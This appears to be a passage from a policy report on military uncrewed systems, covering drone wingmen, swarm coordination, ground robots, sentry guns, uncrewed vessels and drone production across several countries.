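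China's air force has the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing with internal weapons bays. In November 2025 it disclosed that the drone was in service, in a film that showed it flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft, according to i24NEWS's *الصين تكشف تفاصيل جديدة عن طائرتها الشبحية GJ-11*. The formation looks much like the American plan, but the GJ-11's operators sit in a cabin on the ground and control its route, sending instructions as conditions change. The air force can fly the whole cabin to another base on a transport aircraft.

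Știrile ProTV's *Noi imagini cu drona „invizibilă” a Chinei* reports what Shi Xiaoran, one of the GJ-11's operators, told Chinese state television about the drone's first live-fire test. Shi said that thick cloud nearly prevented the drone from locating its target, which it found and hit on a second pass. Nobody has said when the test took place or which weapon the drone used. Indian Defense News' *China Unveils Closer Look At GJ-11 Stealth Combat Drone* (2026) adds that the size of the fleet and the division of work between pilot and software are also unknown. China says that a naval version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship Sichuan in late October 2026, but it has released no footage of this.

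China has therefore put a stealthy combat drone into service before the United States, but has not shown a fighter pilot directing one. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, distinguishes between drones that crewed aircraft send ahead to scout and attack and drones with AI good enough to accompany fighters in air combat. He says in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* that wingmen of the second kind are "not yet a reality". Song may not know about secret projects, but Chinese state media have little reason to understate what their air force can do.

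**Russia.** Sukhoi built the S-70, a heavy flying-wing drone, to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. It has flown for years. Its best-known appearance in the war ended when a Russian fighter shot it down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. The incident shows that Russia was willing to bring the S-70 near the front, and that losing the control link can mean losing a very expensive aircraft. There is no good public evidence that Russia has the S-70 in regular service in any number.

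**United Kingdom.** The British government announced its Storm Fighter programme in July 2026 with £300 million in funding. A week later, BAE Systems presented the Brontanax, an aircraft about the size of a Hawk trainer. A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander would control it from a distance, according to Taylor (2026), in *Autonomous combat aircraft unveiled for Royal Air Force missions*. BAE showed a full-scale mock-up at the Farnborough air show and is preparing a prototype. New Atlas' *BAE Systems unveils Brontanax autonomous loyal wingman* gives 2027 for the first flight and about 2030 for entry into service. According to 45eNord.ca's *Le Royaume-Uni dévoile le programme Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman* (2026), the Royal Navy separately plans to demonstrate an equivalent uncrewed jet for its carriers by the end of 2027 under Project Vanquish.

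British dates deserve some scepticism. In 2021 the government gave Spirit AeroSystems £30 million for Mosquito, a similar drone due to fly by the end of 2023, but it cancelled the project in 2022. Airforce Technology's *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?* lists three more British drones that never reached service and raises the possibility that the ministry will end up buying a foreign one. The air force introduced StormShroud, an electronic warfare drone, in 2025, but it is too slow to keep up with jets.

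**Germany, South Korea and Israel.** German industry is relying partly on the two American designs. FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory* reports that Rheinmetall has agreed with Anduril to offer European production of the Fury or a version of it, and that General Atomics has a similar plan for its own jet with its German affiliate. Both are offers to possible customers, not orders. Helsing, the maker of the HX-2, has also presented a jet, the CA-1 Europa. In South Korea, Korean Air, which also makes aircraft, has built a prototype of a stealthy drone to accompany the country's KF-21 fighter. Israel has decades of experience with armed drones, but the well-known ones are slow propeller aircraft controlled by ground crews, and it has not publicly put a jet wingman into service.

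### How a swarm divides its work

An uncrewed wingman takes its tasks from a pilot, while drones in a swarm also divide some tasks among themselves. Each drone regularly sends the others its position, its remaining battery or fuel, the weapon it carries and any target it has detected. If all the drones have the same information and run the same calculation, they will all assign the tasks the same way. It is simpler for one drone or a ground station to do the calculation for the whole group, but the group loses its coordinator if that machine fails.

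Dividing targets well takes more than sending each drone to the nearest one. In an invented example, drone A is 20 seconds from a radar and 30 from a missile launcher, while drone B is 25 seconds from the radar and 60 from the launcher. If each goes to its nearest target, both hit the radar and the launcher survives. If A takes the radar and B the launcher, B needs 60 seconds to get there. The best plan is to send A to the launcher and B to the radar, which completes both attacks within 30 seconds.

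There are only two ways to pair two drones with two targets, but more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten with ten, so the software needs a method that does not try them all. In one common method, which works like an auction, each drone broadcasts how long it would need for each target, and the drones trade targets until no trade improves the plan.

The same exchange of messages lets a swarm replace its losses. If A falls silent after ten seconds, the others wait a moment, count it as lost and assign the launcher to another drone. But A may have been destroyed, or jamming may have cut its radio while it flies on towards the launcher. If B leaves the radar to cover for A while A is still flying, both hit the launcher and the radar survives. If B stays on the radar and A has been destroyed, the launcher survives. A longer wait makes the first mistake rarer but delays the reassignment, and no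 software can remove the problem, because B has no way to know whether A is still flying.

Jamming can also split a swarm into two groups that cannot communicate. Each group then treats the other as lost and attacks the whole target list, so some targets get two drones while too few are left for others. Larger swarms are harder to keep connected. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, far too many for every drone to communicate directly with every other, so messages are relayed between neighbouring drones and arrive later. Every transmission also helps the enemy find the drones.

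Developers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. It can fly home, continue its last assignment or start searching for targets by itself. This choice matters more for human control than the size of the swarm. A drone that continues its assignment may still be attacking a target a person approved, though nobody can call it back, while one that starts searching will attack whatever its software selects.

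Dividing targets among drones is also different from selecting them. If a commander approves three particular trucks and the drones assign the trucks among themselves, a person has still selected the targets, so the attack is semi-autonomous however closely the drones coordinate.

### What the demonstrations have shown

Large numbers of drones in the air are poor evidence of a swarm in this sense. On 1 November 2026, 2,000 drones formed fifteen themed displays over Zhuhai for the anniversary of China's air force, according to Global Times' *Drone light show marking 77th founding anniversary of PLA Air Force* (2026). Drones in a light show normally follow routes computed in advance, so they do not need to find anything, respond to losses or cope with jamming. Displays have been confused with weapons before. In 2016 a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at the Zhuhai air show, but the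 drones destroyed a missile launcher only in a separate animated film, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026).

When one operator controls many drones, software flies each drone and the operator assigns the tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that China and Sweden are both experimenting with this. A claim about how many drones one person directed means little unless it also describes what that person had to do. One person can launch a hundred drones on fixed routes by pressing a button, but checking a hundred targets before approving an attack on each requires much more of the operator. The US Air Force hopes that one pilot will eventually command several uncrewed jets, but in its October 2026 trial the F-22 pilot directed only one Fury.

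In a 2026 documentary for the Chinese army's 99th anniversary, a drone unit finds and strikes a moving uncrewed vessel off the south-east coast, and at least 13 KVD002 armed drones appear together in one shot. Song suggests in Global Times' *Documentary illustrates PLA’s holistic advancement, significant progress* that drones in such a formation can take on different missions. The footage does not show the operators, so the drones may have coordinated among themselves or been flown by separate crews. The US Army has also disclosed little about a swarm flight at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 16 September 2026. A photograph published by the Council on Foreign Relations shows the drones synchronising before the flight, but the number of drones and operators is not given.

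Evidence of drone groups that allocate targets themselves comes mainly from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian units have reportedly used software from the company Swarmer that lets a few drones coordinate which of them strikes first and when, after people have chosen the target. The most notable Russian case is from May 2025, when seven V2U drones reportedly left their route and attacked together. The reports do not establish that the drones divided the targets among themselves. Seven drones running the same recognition software over the same vehicles might well have converged on them without exchanging messages.

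## Ground robots, sentry guns and uncrewed vessels

Drones have spread through armies much faster than ground robots, mainly because the air has few obstacles and a drone can fly almost straight to its target. A ground robot has to find a way through mud, wire, rubble and parked cars, which also weaken its radio signal, and it often has to do so among people who may be civilians.

### Why land is harder than air

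Even driving a ground robot is difficult. A ditch one metre wide and 20 metres ahead looks like a thin line to a camera one metre above the ground, taking up about a seventh of a degree. At 20 km/h the robot reaches it in less than four seconds. Grass may hide a rock, and the video may not show whether a puddle is deep enough to flood the engine. A driver in the cab feels the vehicle tilt or its wheels start to slip, while a remote operator usually has only the video.

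Ground robots also have worse radio links than aerial drones. High-flying drones usually have a clear line to their operators, but hills and buildings disrupt the signals to a ground vehicle, as The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* explains. Even on open ground the signal fades faster, because when both antennas are close to the ground, the wave reflected off it largely cancels the direct one beyond a certain distance. Doubling the distance then leaves only about a sixteenth of the signal's power, compared with a quarter in free space.

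A ground robot that loses its control link can stop, whereas most small drones crash. But it then stands in the open, perhaps with a loaded gun, and enemy soldiers can destroy it, capture it or ambush the crew that comes to fetch it.

The hardest part of using ground robots in combat is distinguishing between the people nearby. Air defences target fast metal objects in a sky with few civilians, while a robot in a town encounters soldiers, residents, medics and people trying to surrender, all of about the same size and temperature. Carrying supplies has therefore proved much easier for ground robots than fighting.

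### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia learned how hard combat is for ground robots when it deployed the Uran-9 in Syria. The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), its designers expected three or four to work as a team, with operators up to three kilometres away, or six kilometres for a whole team.

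In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, described the vehicle's problems in Syria to a conference. Among low buildings, operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for as long as an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed once, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. Rollers and springs kept breaking. The sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, and one sensor often reported objects on the ground and in the air that were not threats.

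The faults made each other worse. An operator 400 metres behind the Uran-9 was within range of the machine guns firing at it, so the robot hardly kept anyone out of danger. Its weapons and sights were unsteady on the move, so it had to stop to shoot, which made it easier to hit. Each breakdown brought repair crews forward. Part of the failure was ordinary bad engineering rather than a problem peculiar to robots, because tank designers learned to steady a gun on the move decades ago. Bendett points out that the warning signs were public, since a test video filmed on a large open field showed the Uran-9 firing its machine guns while driving but its cannon only when standing still.

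Anisimov concluded that such robots would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He thought that until then armies should use them once, against fixed and well-defended positions, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby. He worked for the ministry that was buying the vehicle, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

Within months, Task & Purpose reported that the Russian army was adopting the Uran-9 anyway. There is no good public evidence that the vehicle has since been used in serious fighting in Ukraine, where Russia has relied on smaller and cheaper machines.

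Anisimov's forecast that ground robots would be of little use in combat until at least 2028 has held up only in part. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months. Ukraine's government likes to advertise such successes, and most of its ground robots deliver supplies or bring back the wounded, but that many missions still suggests the robots are more useful than Anisimov expected. Better communications links help explain the difference, as Ukrainian crews often connect to their robots through satellite terminals or relay drones overhead, which carry the signal past hills and buildings.

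### South Korea's sentry guns

A sentry gun avoids many of these problems because it stays in one place. It needs no route, it can use a cable instead of a radio, and its owner can choose a site where few civilians go. South Korean companies have developed two models. Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006, and DODAAM, a smaller firm, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, found only one other model in the world, Israel's Sentry Tech.

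The SGR-A1 has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that it can spot people about 3.2 kilometres away by day and half as far at night. It can give a spoken warning and recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises their hands. Its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres.

Someone walking at 5 km/h needs nearly half an hour to get from the edge of the robot's daytime view to within range of its gun, and about ten minutes from the edge of its night view. Trees and slopes will often shorten these times. Even so, a sentry gun used against people on foot is rarely under the time pressure that led navies to let Phalanx fire by itself.

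The more powerful Super aEgis II has a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, a colour camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. DODAAM says it can detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Its turret can turn through a full circle at 60 degrees a second. The system can reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing, and DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. But SIPRI found that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, and so cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

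DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to detect, question and fire on intruders by itself. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, and the company added safeguards and three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot. According to DODAAM, all its users had chosen this mode by the time of the SIPRI study. They reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the guns to protect air bases and other important sites.

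The Super aEgis II can therefore fire without human help, and only its settings prevent it from doing so. StrategyPage (2020), a less careful source, reports that most of the safeguards can be changed at a customer's request. StrategyPage could not establish whether the gun had ever shot anyone in automatic mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the gun as a machine that detects and fires at people by itself. The design allows this, but the gun's known owners say they do not use it that way.

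The dispute over whether the SGR-A1 could also fire without an operator's order is harder to settle. Velez-Green collected the evidence that it could. A university report for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations all described an autonomous function, though the news reports may well have repeated one another. Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. That seems a weak inference, since an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode.

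Samsung twice denied that the robots had an automatic firing mode. In 2007 the company insisted that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Velez-Green replies that after so much bad press about killer robots, neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode. He may be right, but then the denials are not evidence for or against it.

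Later evidence favours Samsung. SIPRI reports that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder over the robot's audio system and decided whether to fire. Each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Army Technology, reporting on a trial in 2010, likewise describes a person ordering the robot to open fire. The guns the army tested probably had a human in the loop. It is unknown whether Samsung ever built a version without one.

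Sources disagree on where the guns were placed. Velez-Green writes that the South Korean army tested them in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas, and that several were later reported operational. Army Technology places the trial at a guard post on the zone's southern side. SIPRI says South Korea never fielded them in the DMZ because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. It says the army instead tried them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the model had been retired by 2017. The accounts may be compatible, since the army could have tested the guns in the DMZ without fielding them there. The ban is weak evidence that they were never fielded in the zone, because both Koreas have kept armed guard posts inside it.

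### Would it be safe to let them fire?

Velez-Green wants South Korea to have sentry guns with a human on the loop. He argues that guards get tired and bored, and that operators watching several guns could not approve every shot if attackers came in waves or at many points at once. Seoul is only about 55 kilometres from the border, so the defenders have little room to fall back. He thinks guns that fire without waiting for approval would help deter an attack by making it more likely to fail.

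His argument depends on civilians being absent from the DMZ. He says that none live in the heavily fortified zone, that most refugees from the North travel through China instead, and that Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the SGR-A1 to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy. Some lawyers reason similarly. SIPRI reports disagreement over whether a gun that cannot recognise civilians is always unlawful in automatic mode or could be lawful in a place like the DMZ.

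But people who are not enemies also enter the zone. In September 2026 mines wounded three South Korean soldiers clearing a route there for a joint inspection with the United Nations Command, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*. If an automatic gun had covered that ground, someone would have had to know about the patrol and switch the gun off. Defectors also cross occasionally, and they have good reason to hide until they are close. Velez-Green accepts that an operator would probably be too late to save the first people a gun shot by mistake and could only prevent further deaths.

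### A shortage of conscripts

South Korea is running short of young men to guard the border. Its active force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back expects the number of conscripts to drop from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000, based on about 118,000 births in 2023. These figures seem consistent only if the 118,000 are all boys and the 160,000 are all the conscripts serving at one time, since most serve for about a year and a half.

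South Korea's government wants to cut the number of troops guarding its roughly 250-kilometre border with North Korea from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. AI surveillance systems would do more of the watching, and mobile units would respond to alarms. The army plans to modernise its border sensors by 2028 and to have an AI system for managing border operations by 2033. The first specialised guard groups are due to start work in October 2027, so that ordinary combat brigades no longer have to rotate through border duty.

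These plans use machines to keep watch and leave soldiers to respond to anyone who approaches. This is more modest than an automatic gun, but South Korea has failed at it before. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that the country halted an early plan to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors were unreliable and could not detect people trying to cross. Cameras and software have improved greatly since then, but hills, fog and wild animals can still make detection difficult.

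Israel's experience on the Gaza border is also discouraging. Its army relied on cameras and remotely operated guns there, including Sentry Tech. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras, communications towers and gun positions. Operators could no longer see or shoot, and too few soldiers were nearby to hold the fence. A smaller South Korean border force would depend heavily on its sensors surviving the first minutes of an attack.

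The shortage of soldiers may also reduce how closely people supervise the machines. Replacing a two-person guard post with an SGR-A1, an operator and a commander frees no soldiers. Soldiers are freed only when the same two people oversee several guns or cameras, which leaves less attention for each. Falling birth rates therefore push South Korea towards more automation even if North Korea builds no robots.

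In July 2026 the South Korean government chose Hanwha's Arion-SMET, a ground robot that will mostly carry loads for the army. According to a Hanwha spokesperson cited in *Hanwha's Arion-SMET UGV selected for Korean army requirement*, it would be the army's first operational uncrewed ground vehicle. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET Wins Military Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Project* gave August as the earliest date for a production contract. The vehicle should enter service in 2027 or 2028, and will also scout routes and move casualties. An analyst quoted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter calls the requirement "arithmetic rather than doctrine", meaning that the army needs to free soldiers from carrying loads so that they can fight.

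South Korea has not yet committed to a dedicated combat robot, but the Arion-SMET can take a remote weapon station. Hanwha unveiled a similar model with a machine gun in 2021, and a frontline division tried it out. *Robots first, soldiers follow*, in The Straits Times, describes an October 2026 exercise in which smoke-laying drones and uncrewed vehicles went ahead to look for threats, and other vehicles cleared obstacles before crewed forces followed. The army presented the exercise as a picture of 2040. The army has had an experimental uncrewed combat unit since January 2026, and its logistics command has commissioned a study of robots for supply, maintenance and medical work (Hwang, 2026, *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*).

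### Bulldozers, carriers and armed dogs

Most ground robots in regular use elsewhere also move things, dig or deal with explosives.

| State | System | What it carries | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Panda (D9 bulldozer) | Bulldozer blade | Combat use |
| Israel | Uncrewed M113 carrier | Explosives, in one version | Combat use |
| Russia | Courier | Supplies, mines or a weapon | Combat use |
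| China | Sharp Claw I | Light machine gun | Reported service |
| China | Robot "wolves" | Supplies or a rifle | Exercises |
| South Korea | Arion-SMET | Supplies and casualties | Chosen for production |
| Germany | Gereon | Supplies and casualties | Use by Ukraine |
| United Kingdom | T7 | Bomb-disposal tools | Service |
| United States | S-MET | Supplies | Service |
| United States | Robotic Combat Vehicle | Weapons | Stopped in 2025 |

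Israel has used large ground robots in combat more than the other Western-aligned states. Its army has long sent D9 bulldozers ahead of its troops to level roads and clear rubble, which exposes the drivers to mines and ambushes first. Since October 2023 it has increasingly used an uncrewed version, in Gaza and later in Lebanon. Al-Monitor (2025) describes an operator at a trade fair in Alabama driving one on a test site in Israel. The army calls it the Panda, and the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it the RobDozer (Lappin, *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*). The robot is an ordinary D9 fitted with a kit, which Ynetnews reports can go on other vehicles too. Converting a D9 is much cheaper than designing a robot from scratch, and its engine and tracks already work, unlike the Uran-9's.

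Israel has used uncrewed M113s, which are old armoured troop carriers, in Gaza since at least 2024. Reuters' *Anatomy of destruction* (2026) found that in the weeks before the October 2025 ceasefire, the army widely used M113s packed with one to three tons of explosives in Gaza City. Together with airstrikes and bulldozers, they levelled large areas of buildings. Most residents, but not all, had fled after Israeli warnings. The destruction the M113s caused did not depend on autonomy; they are about as simple as military robots can be, since someone only has to steer one to a building and detonate it.

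Israeli engineers also send small robots into tunnels to take photographs, most recently in Bint Jbail in southern Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yaron Sarig, a retired colonel who heads an Israeli AI and autonomy programme, calls the war of 2023 to 2025 the first robotics war. An official of Israel Aerospace Industries spoke more cautiously of a "niche" development in Breaking Defense's *For Israel, Gaza conflict is evolutionary ground for robotic vehicles* (2024). For ground robots, "niche" seems more accurate, because they did a few dangerous jobs while crewed vehicles did most of the work.

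Russia's Courier is a low tracked vehicle that usually carries supplies forward or wounded soldiers back. Russian troops have also mounted machine guns and grenade launchers on it. In an assault near Avdiivka in 2024, they sent several armed robots ahead, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. Slow vehicles in the open, crewed or not, are easy targets for FPV drones. No one died when the robots were destroyed, however, and the defenders revealed their positions by attacking them.

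Vestner and Lusenti cite China's Sharp Claw I, a small tracked robot, as a sign of progress in a field where China used to be weak. China's four-legged robots have attracted far more attention. Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and larger "wolves" appeared in the September 2025 parade. Legged robots can climb stairs and rubble that stop wheeled ones, but they carry little and their batteries run down quickly. Soldiers appear to control them from nearby in the public footage, which comes largely from state television and is therefore unlikely to show failures such as falls or lost signals.

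The United States has repeatedly started armed ground robot programmes and then dropped them. It sent three robots with machine guns to Iraq in 2007 but never let them fire in combat. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that included armed robots. The Marine Corps also gave up a four-legged pack robot because its engine was too noisy. In 2025 the Army stopped its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme over concerns about the price of a vehicle that a cheap drone could destroy. The S-MET, a small wheeled vehicle that carries an infantry squad's equipment, has survived, as have many bomb-disposal robots.

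British soldiers have used robots for bomb disposal since the 1970s, when they sent the remote-controlled Wheelbarrow to car bombs in Northern Ireland. They now use the T7. The army has also tried cargo robots, including the Mission Master from Germany's Rheinmetall, which comes in versions for carrying supplies, casualties or weapons. German companies make many such robots, but the German military has few in its own units. ARX Robotics, a Munich company, has supplied its Gereon carriers to Ukraine, where they can be tested in wartime conditions that German training grounds can't reproduce.

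### Why a submarine has to decide more for itself

There are fewer obstacles at sea than on land, but a submerged vessel has almost no communications link. Seawater absorbs radio waves within metres, except at very low frequencies, which need enormous transmitters on land and carry only short messages. Satellite navigation does not work underwater either. An uncrewed submarine has to estimate its position from its own movements, and it corrects the error that builds up over time by surfacing or by matching the seabed to a map.

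Sound travels far under water, but slowly. It covers about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a question from a submarine 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another ten. A ship doing 30 km/h moves about 170 metres in those 20 seconds. Sound also carries very little data. At a thousand bits a second, a 100-kilobyte picture takes more than 13 minutes to send. An enemy may also be able to locate the submarine from the sound.

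An uncrewed submarine cannot be controlled remotely like an FPV drone unless it trails a cable, as many mine-disposal robots do. It must steer, avoid fishing nets and deal with a failing pump by itself, but it does not have to choose targets. Its owners can make it surface for permission before every attack, or restrict it to listening and laying mines in places people have chosen. But surfacing takes time and may reveal its position, so navies that want uncrewed submarines to attack moving ships will be tempted to let them do so without permission.

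People can steer uncrewed surface vessels from shore by radio and satellite. But nobody is aboard to repair an engine that fails after two weeks at sea, the software must follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and other boats can easily seize them. In 2022 Iranian ships twice picked up small American drones at sea, then returned them.

### What the seven have in the water

Much of the interest in uncrewed boats comes from their use by Ukraine, which is not one of the seven countries in this report. With hardly any navy left, Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships using small boats full of explosives, and much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet withdrew from Crimea to ports further east. Operators steered the boats by satellite link and watched the target on video, so the attacks relied on cheap remote control and needed little autonomy.

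The American navy has mostly tried larger vessels. Sea Hunter, a slim ship designed to follow submarines for weeks, has crossed the Pacific. So has the Ranger, a converted supply vessel that has launched a missile from a container on its deck. Sailors sometimes board such ships to maintain them or bring them into harbour. The navy has also bought small fast boats in greater numbers since seeing what Ukraine could do with them. Its underwater vehicles range from robots that a sailor can carry to the Orca, a very large submarine built by Boeing that can lay mines. The Orca arrived years late and well over budget, even though Boeing had experience with earlier uncrewed submarines.

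China showed a large uncrewed submarine, the HSU001, at its 2019 parade and larger ones at its 2025 parade. Its shipbuilders have also exhibited armed uncrewed surface vessels, from small boats to a three-hulled ship with a helicopter deck. The 2025 parade suggests that China is now developing uncrewed systems across the full range of air, land and sea. In 2023 Vestner and Lusenti thought that only the United States was both developing and buying systems across that range. But a parade reveals even less about a submarine than about an aircraft, because it doesn't show how quiet the submarine is, how long it can stay submerged or whether it can return from a mission.

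Israel has used the Protector, a small patrol boat with a remotely controlled machine gun, since the 2000s. Its newer Seagull hunts mines and submarines, and the BlueWhale is an uncrewed submarine that gathers intelligence. South Korea's navy wants crewed ships to work with uncrewed boats and submarines, partly because, like the army, it is short of personnel. Local companies have built armed patrol boats for this, but operating crewed and uncrewed vessels together is further from regular use than the border sensors.

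During the Cold War, Germany operated minesweeping boats by remote control from a ship at a safe distance. German companies now offer uncrewed submarines for watching cables and pipelines, and Helsing has developed a small underwater glider that listens for submarines. The British navy is replacing crewed minehunters with uncrewed boats and is testing Excalibur, its largest uncrewed submarine so far. Both countries mainly want to protect the seabed and find Russian submarines, jobs that involve long searches and seldom require a weapon.

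Russia has done less with uncrewed vessels. Vestner and Lusenti blame a lack of expertise and money. It learned from its losses, though, and in 2025 one of its own explosive boats hit a Ukrainian reconnaissance ship near the mouth of the Danube. Its Poseidon project is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. After launch, the torpedo would have to navigate for days with little or no contact. It would still be only semi-autonomous by the usual definitions, because people would have chosen its target before launch.

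## Factories, parts, money and the pace of adoption

A prototype adds little to a country's military strength until factories can build it in large numbers and troops know how to use it. Suppliers have to make the parts, factories have to assemble them, a defense ministry has to buy the finished systems, and instructors have to train crews. Engineers then change the design as crews find out what fails. The slowest of these steps sets the pace of adoption.

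Ukraine has shortened this cycle more than any of the seven states. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry certified 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. One soldier told Steckler that his side does not worry about new drones failing, because troops stop using the bad ones. That approach makes sense for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and has its pilot several kilometres away, but it would be reckless for a jet that flies beside crewed fighters.

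Pilot training is harder to speed up. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while the Marine Corps has courses of two to fifteen days. Short courses may be enough if terminal guidance takes over the hardest part of the flight. If not, the United States could have far more drones than people who can fly them well.

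### Drones built, ordered and promised

Published production figures mix completed drones with factory capacity, orders and government goals. They also mix small quadcopters with long-range drones that cost a hundred times as much.

| State | Built | Claimed or estimated capacity | Orders | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 300,000–400,000 small drones a year | No reliable total | Include 1,320 Ukrainian F10 drones | 340,000 small drones by 2027; at least a million for the Army by 2028 |
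| Russia | About 1.4 million of all types in 2024 | Over 15,000 FPV drones a day; over 36,000 Gerans a year | Undisclosed | 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukraine |
| China | Over 80 percent of the world commercial market; military output undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

**Russia.** First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said in June 2026 that Russian manufacturers could build more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, about as many as they built in a month in 2023, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). That would be about 5.5 million a year, but Manturov was describing capacity, not actual production. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia plans to build 7.3 million in 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026). That would require 20,000 a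 day, a third more than the 15,000 Manturov cited. Syrskyi's figure comes from military intelligence, and Ukraine has some interest in stressing the Russian threat when it addresses the allies who supply it.

Older figures allow a rough check. Vladimir Putin said that Russia built about 1.4 million drones in 2024. Bloomberg calculated from Russian statistics that output grew by about 68 percent in 2025 and was 117 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to ZAXID.NET's summary, *Росія різко наростила виробництво дронів, попри проблеми в оборонній промисловості* (2026). If growth stayed at the April rate all year, Russia would build about 5.1 million drones in 2026, close to Manturov's figure and well below Syrskyi's. The match with Manturov's figure may be partly luck, because the statistics also cover related aviation equipment and may measure the value of output rather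 than the number of units.

Ukraine estimates that Russia can build more than 36,000 long-range Geran drones a year, or about 3,000 a month. Yet Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025. It may have been using up stocks, the estimate may be low, or the launches may have included many cheap decoys.

Russia plans to build more strike drones. According to leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom, a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan is supposed to make an extra 500 tonnes a year of fibre for military and aerospace use by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that this would be enough for 28,000 more strike drones a year, a rise of about 78 percent (*Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів*, 2026, summarising Politico's reporting). Satellite images from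 May to July 2026 show cleared ground beside the existing plant, so construction seems to have begun. But the carbon fibre is only for the drones' bodies, and Russia would also need 28,000 more engines, warheads and sets of electronics a year.

**United States.** The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme has a little over $1 billion to buy 340,000 small drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. American firms now assemble roughly that many drones in a year. Ukraine, with a much smaller economy, plans to build 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, at least twenty times as many.

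**China.** No official figure for military drones exists, so the best evidence of China's capacity is commercial. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American civilian market and more than 80 percent of the world's. A factory that builds camera drones has the motors, batteries and flight controllers for an attack drone, though it would still need warheads, fuzes and radios that can withstand jamming. China probably has the largest reserve of drone-making capacity in the world, but outsiders do not know how much of it the military has tried to use.

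### Chinese parts

An FPV quadcopter needs four electric motors, a battery, a flight controller, a camera and a radio. The motors contain strong magnets made with rare earth metals, most of which China refines. China also makes many of the batteries and is on course to dominate the older kinds of chip that run flight controls, sensors and communications.

American law restricts Chinese components in weapons, which makes American drones expensive. The Pentagon expects to pay about $3,000 for a drone, while Ukraine usually pays less than $1,000. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler says building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", which may be true of some parts but can hardly be true of whole drones. Labour adds to the difference. A Ukrainian electronics firm told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American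 earns.

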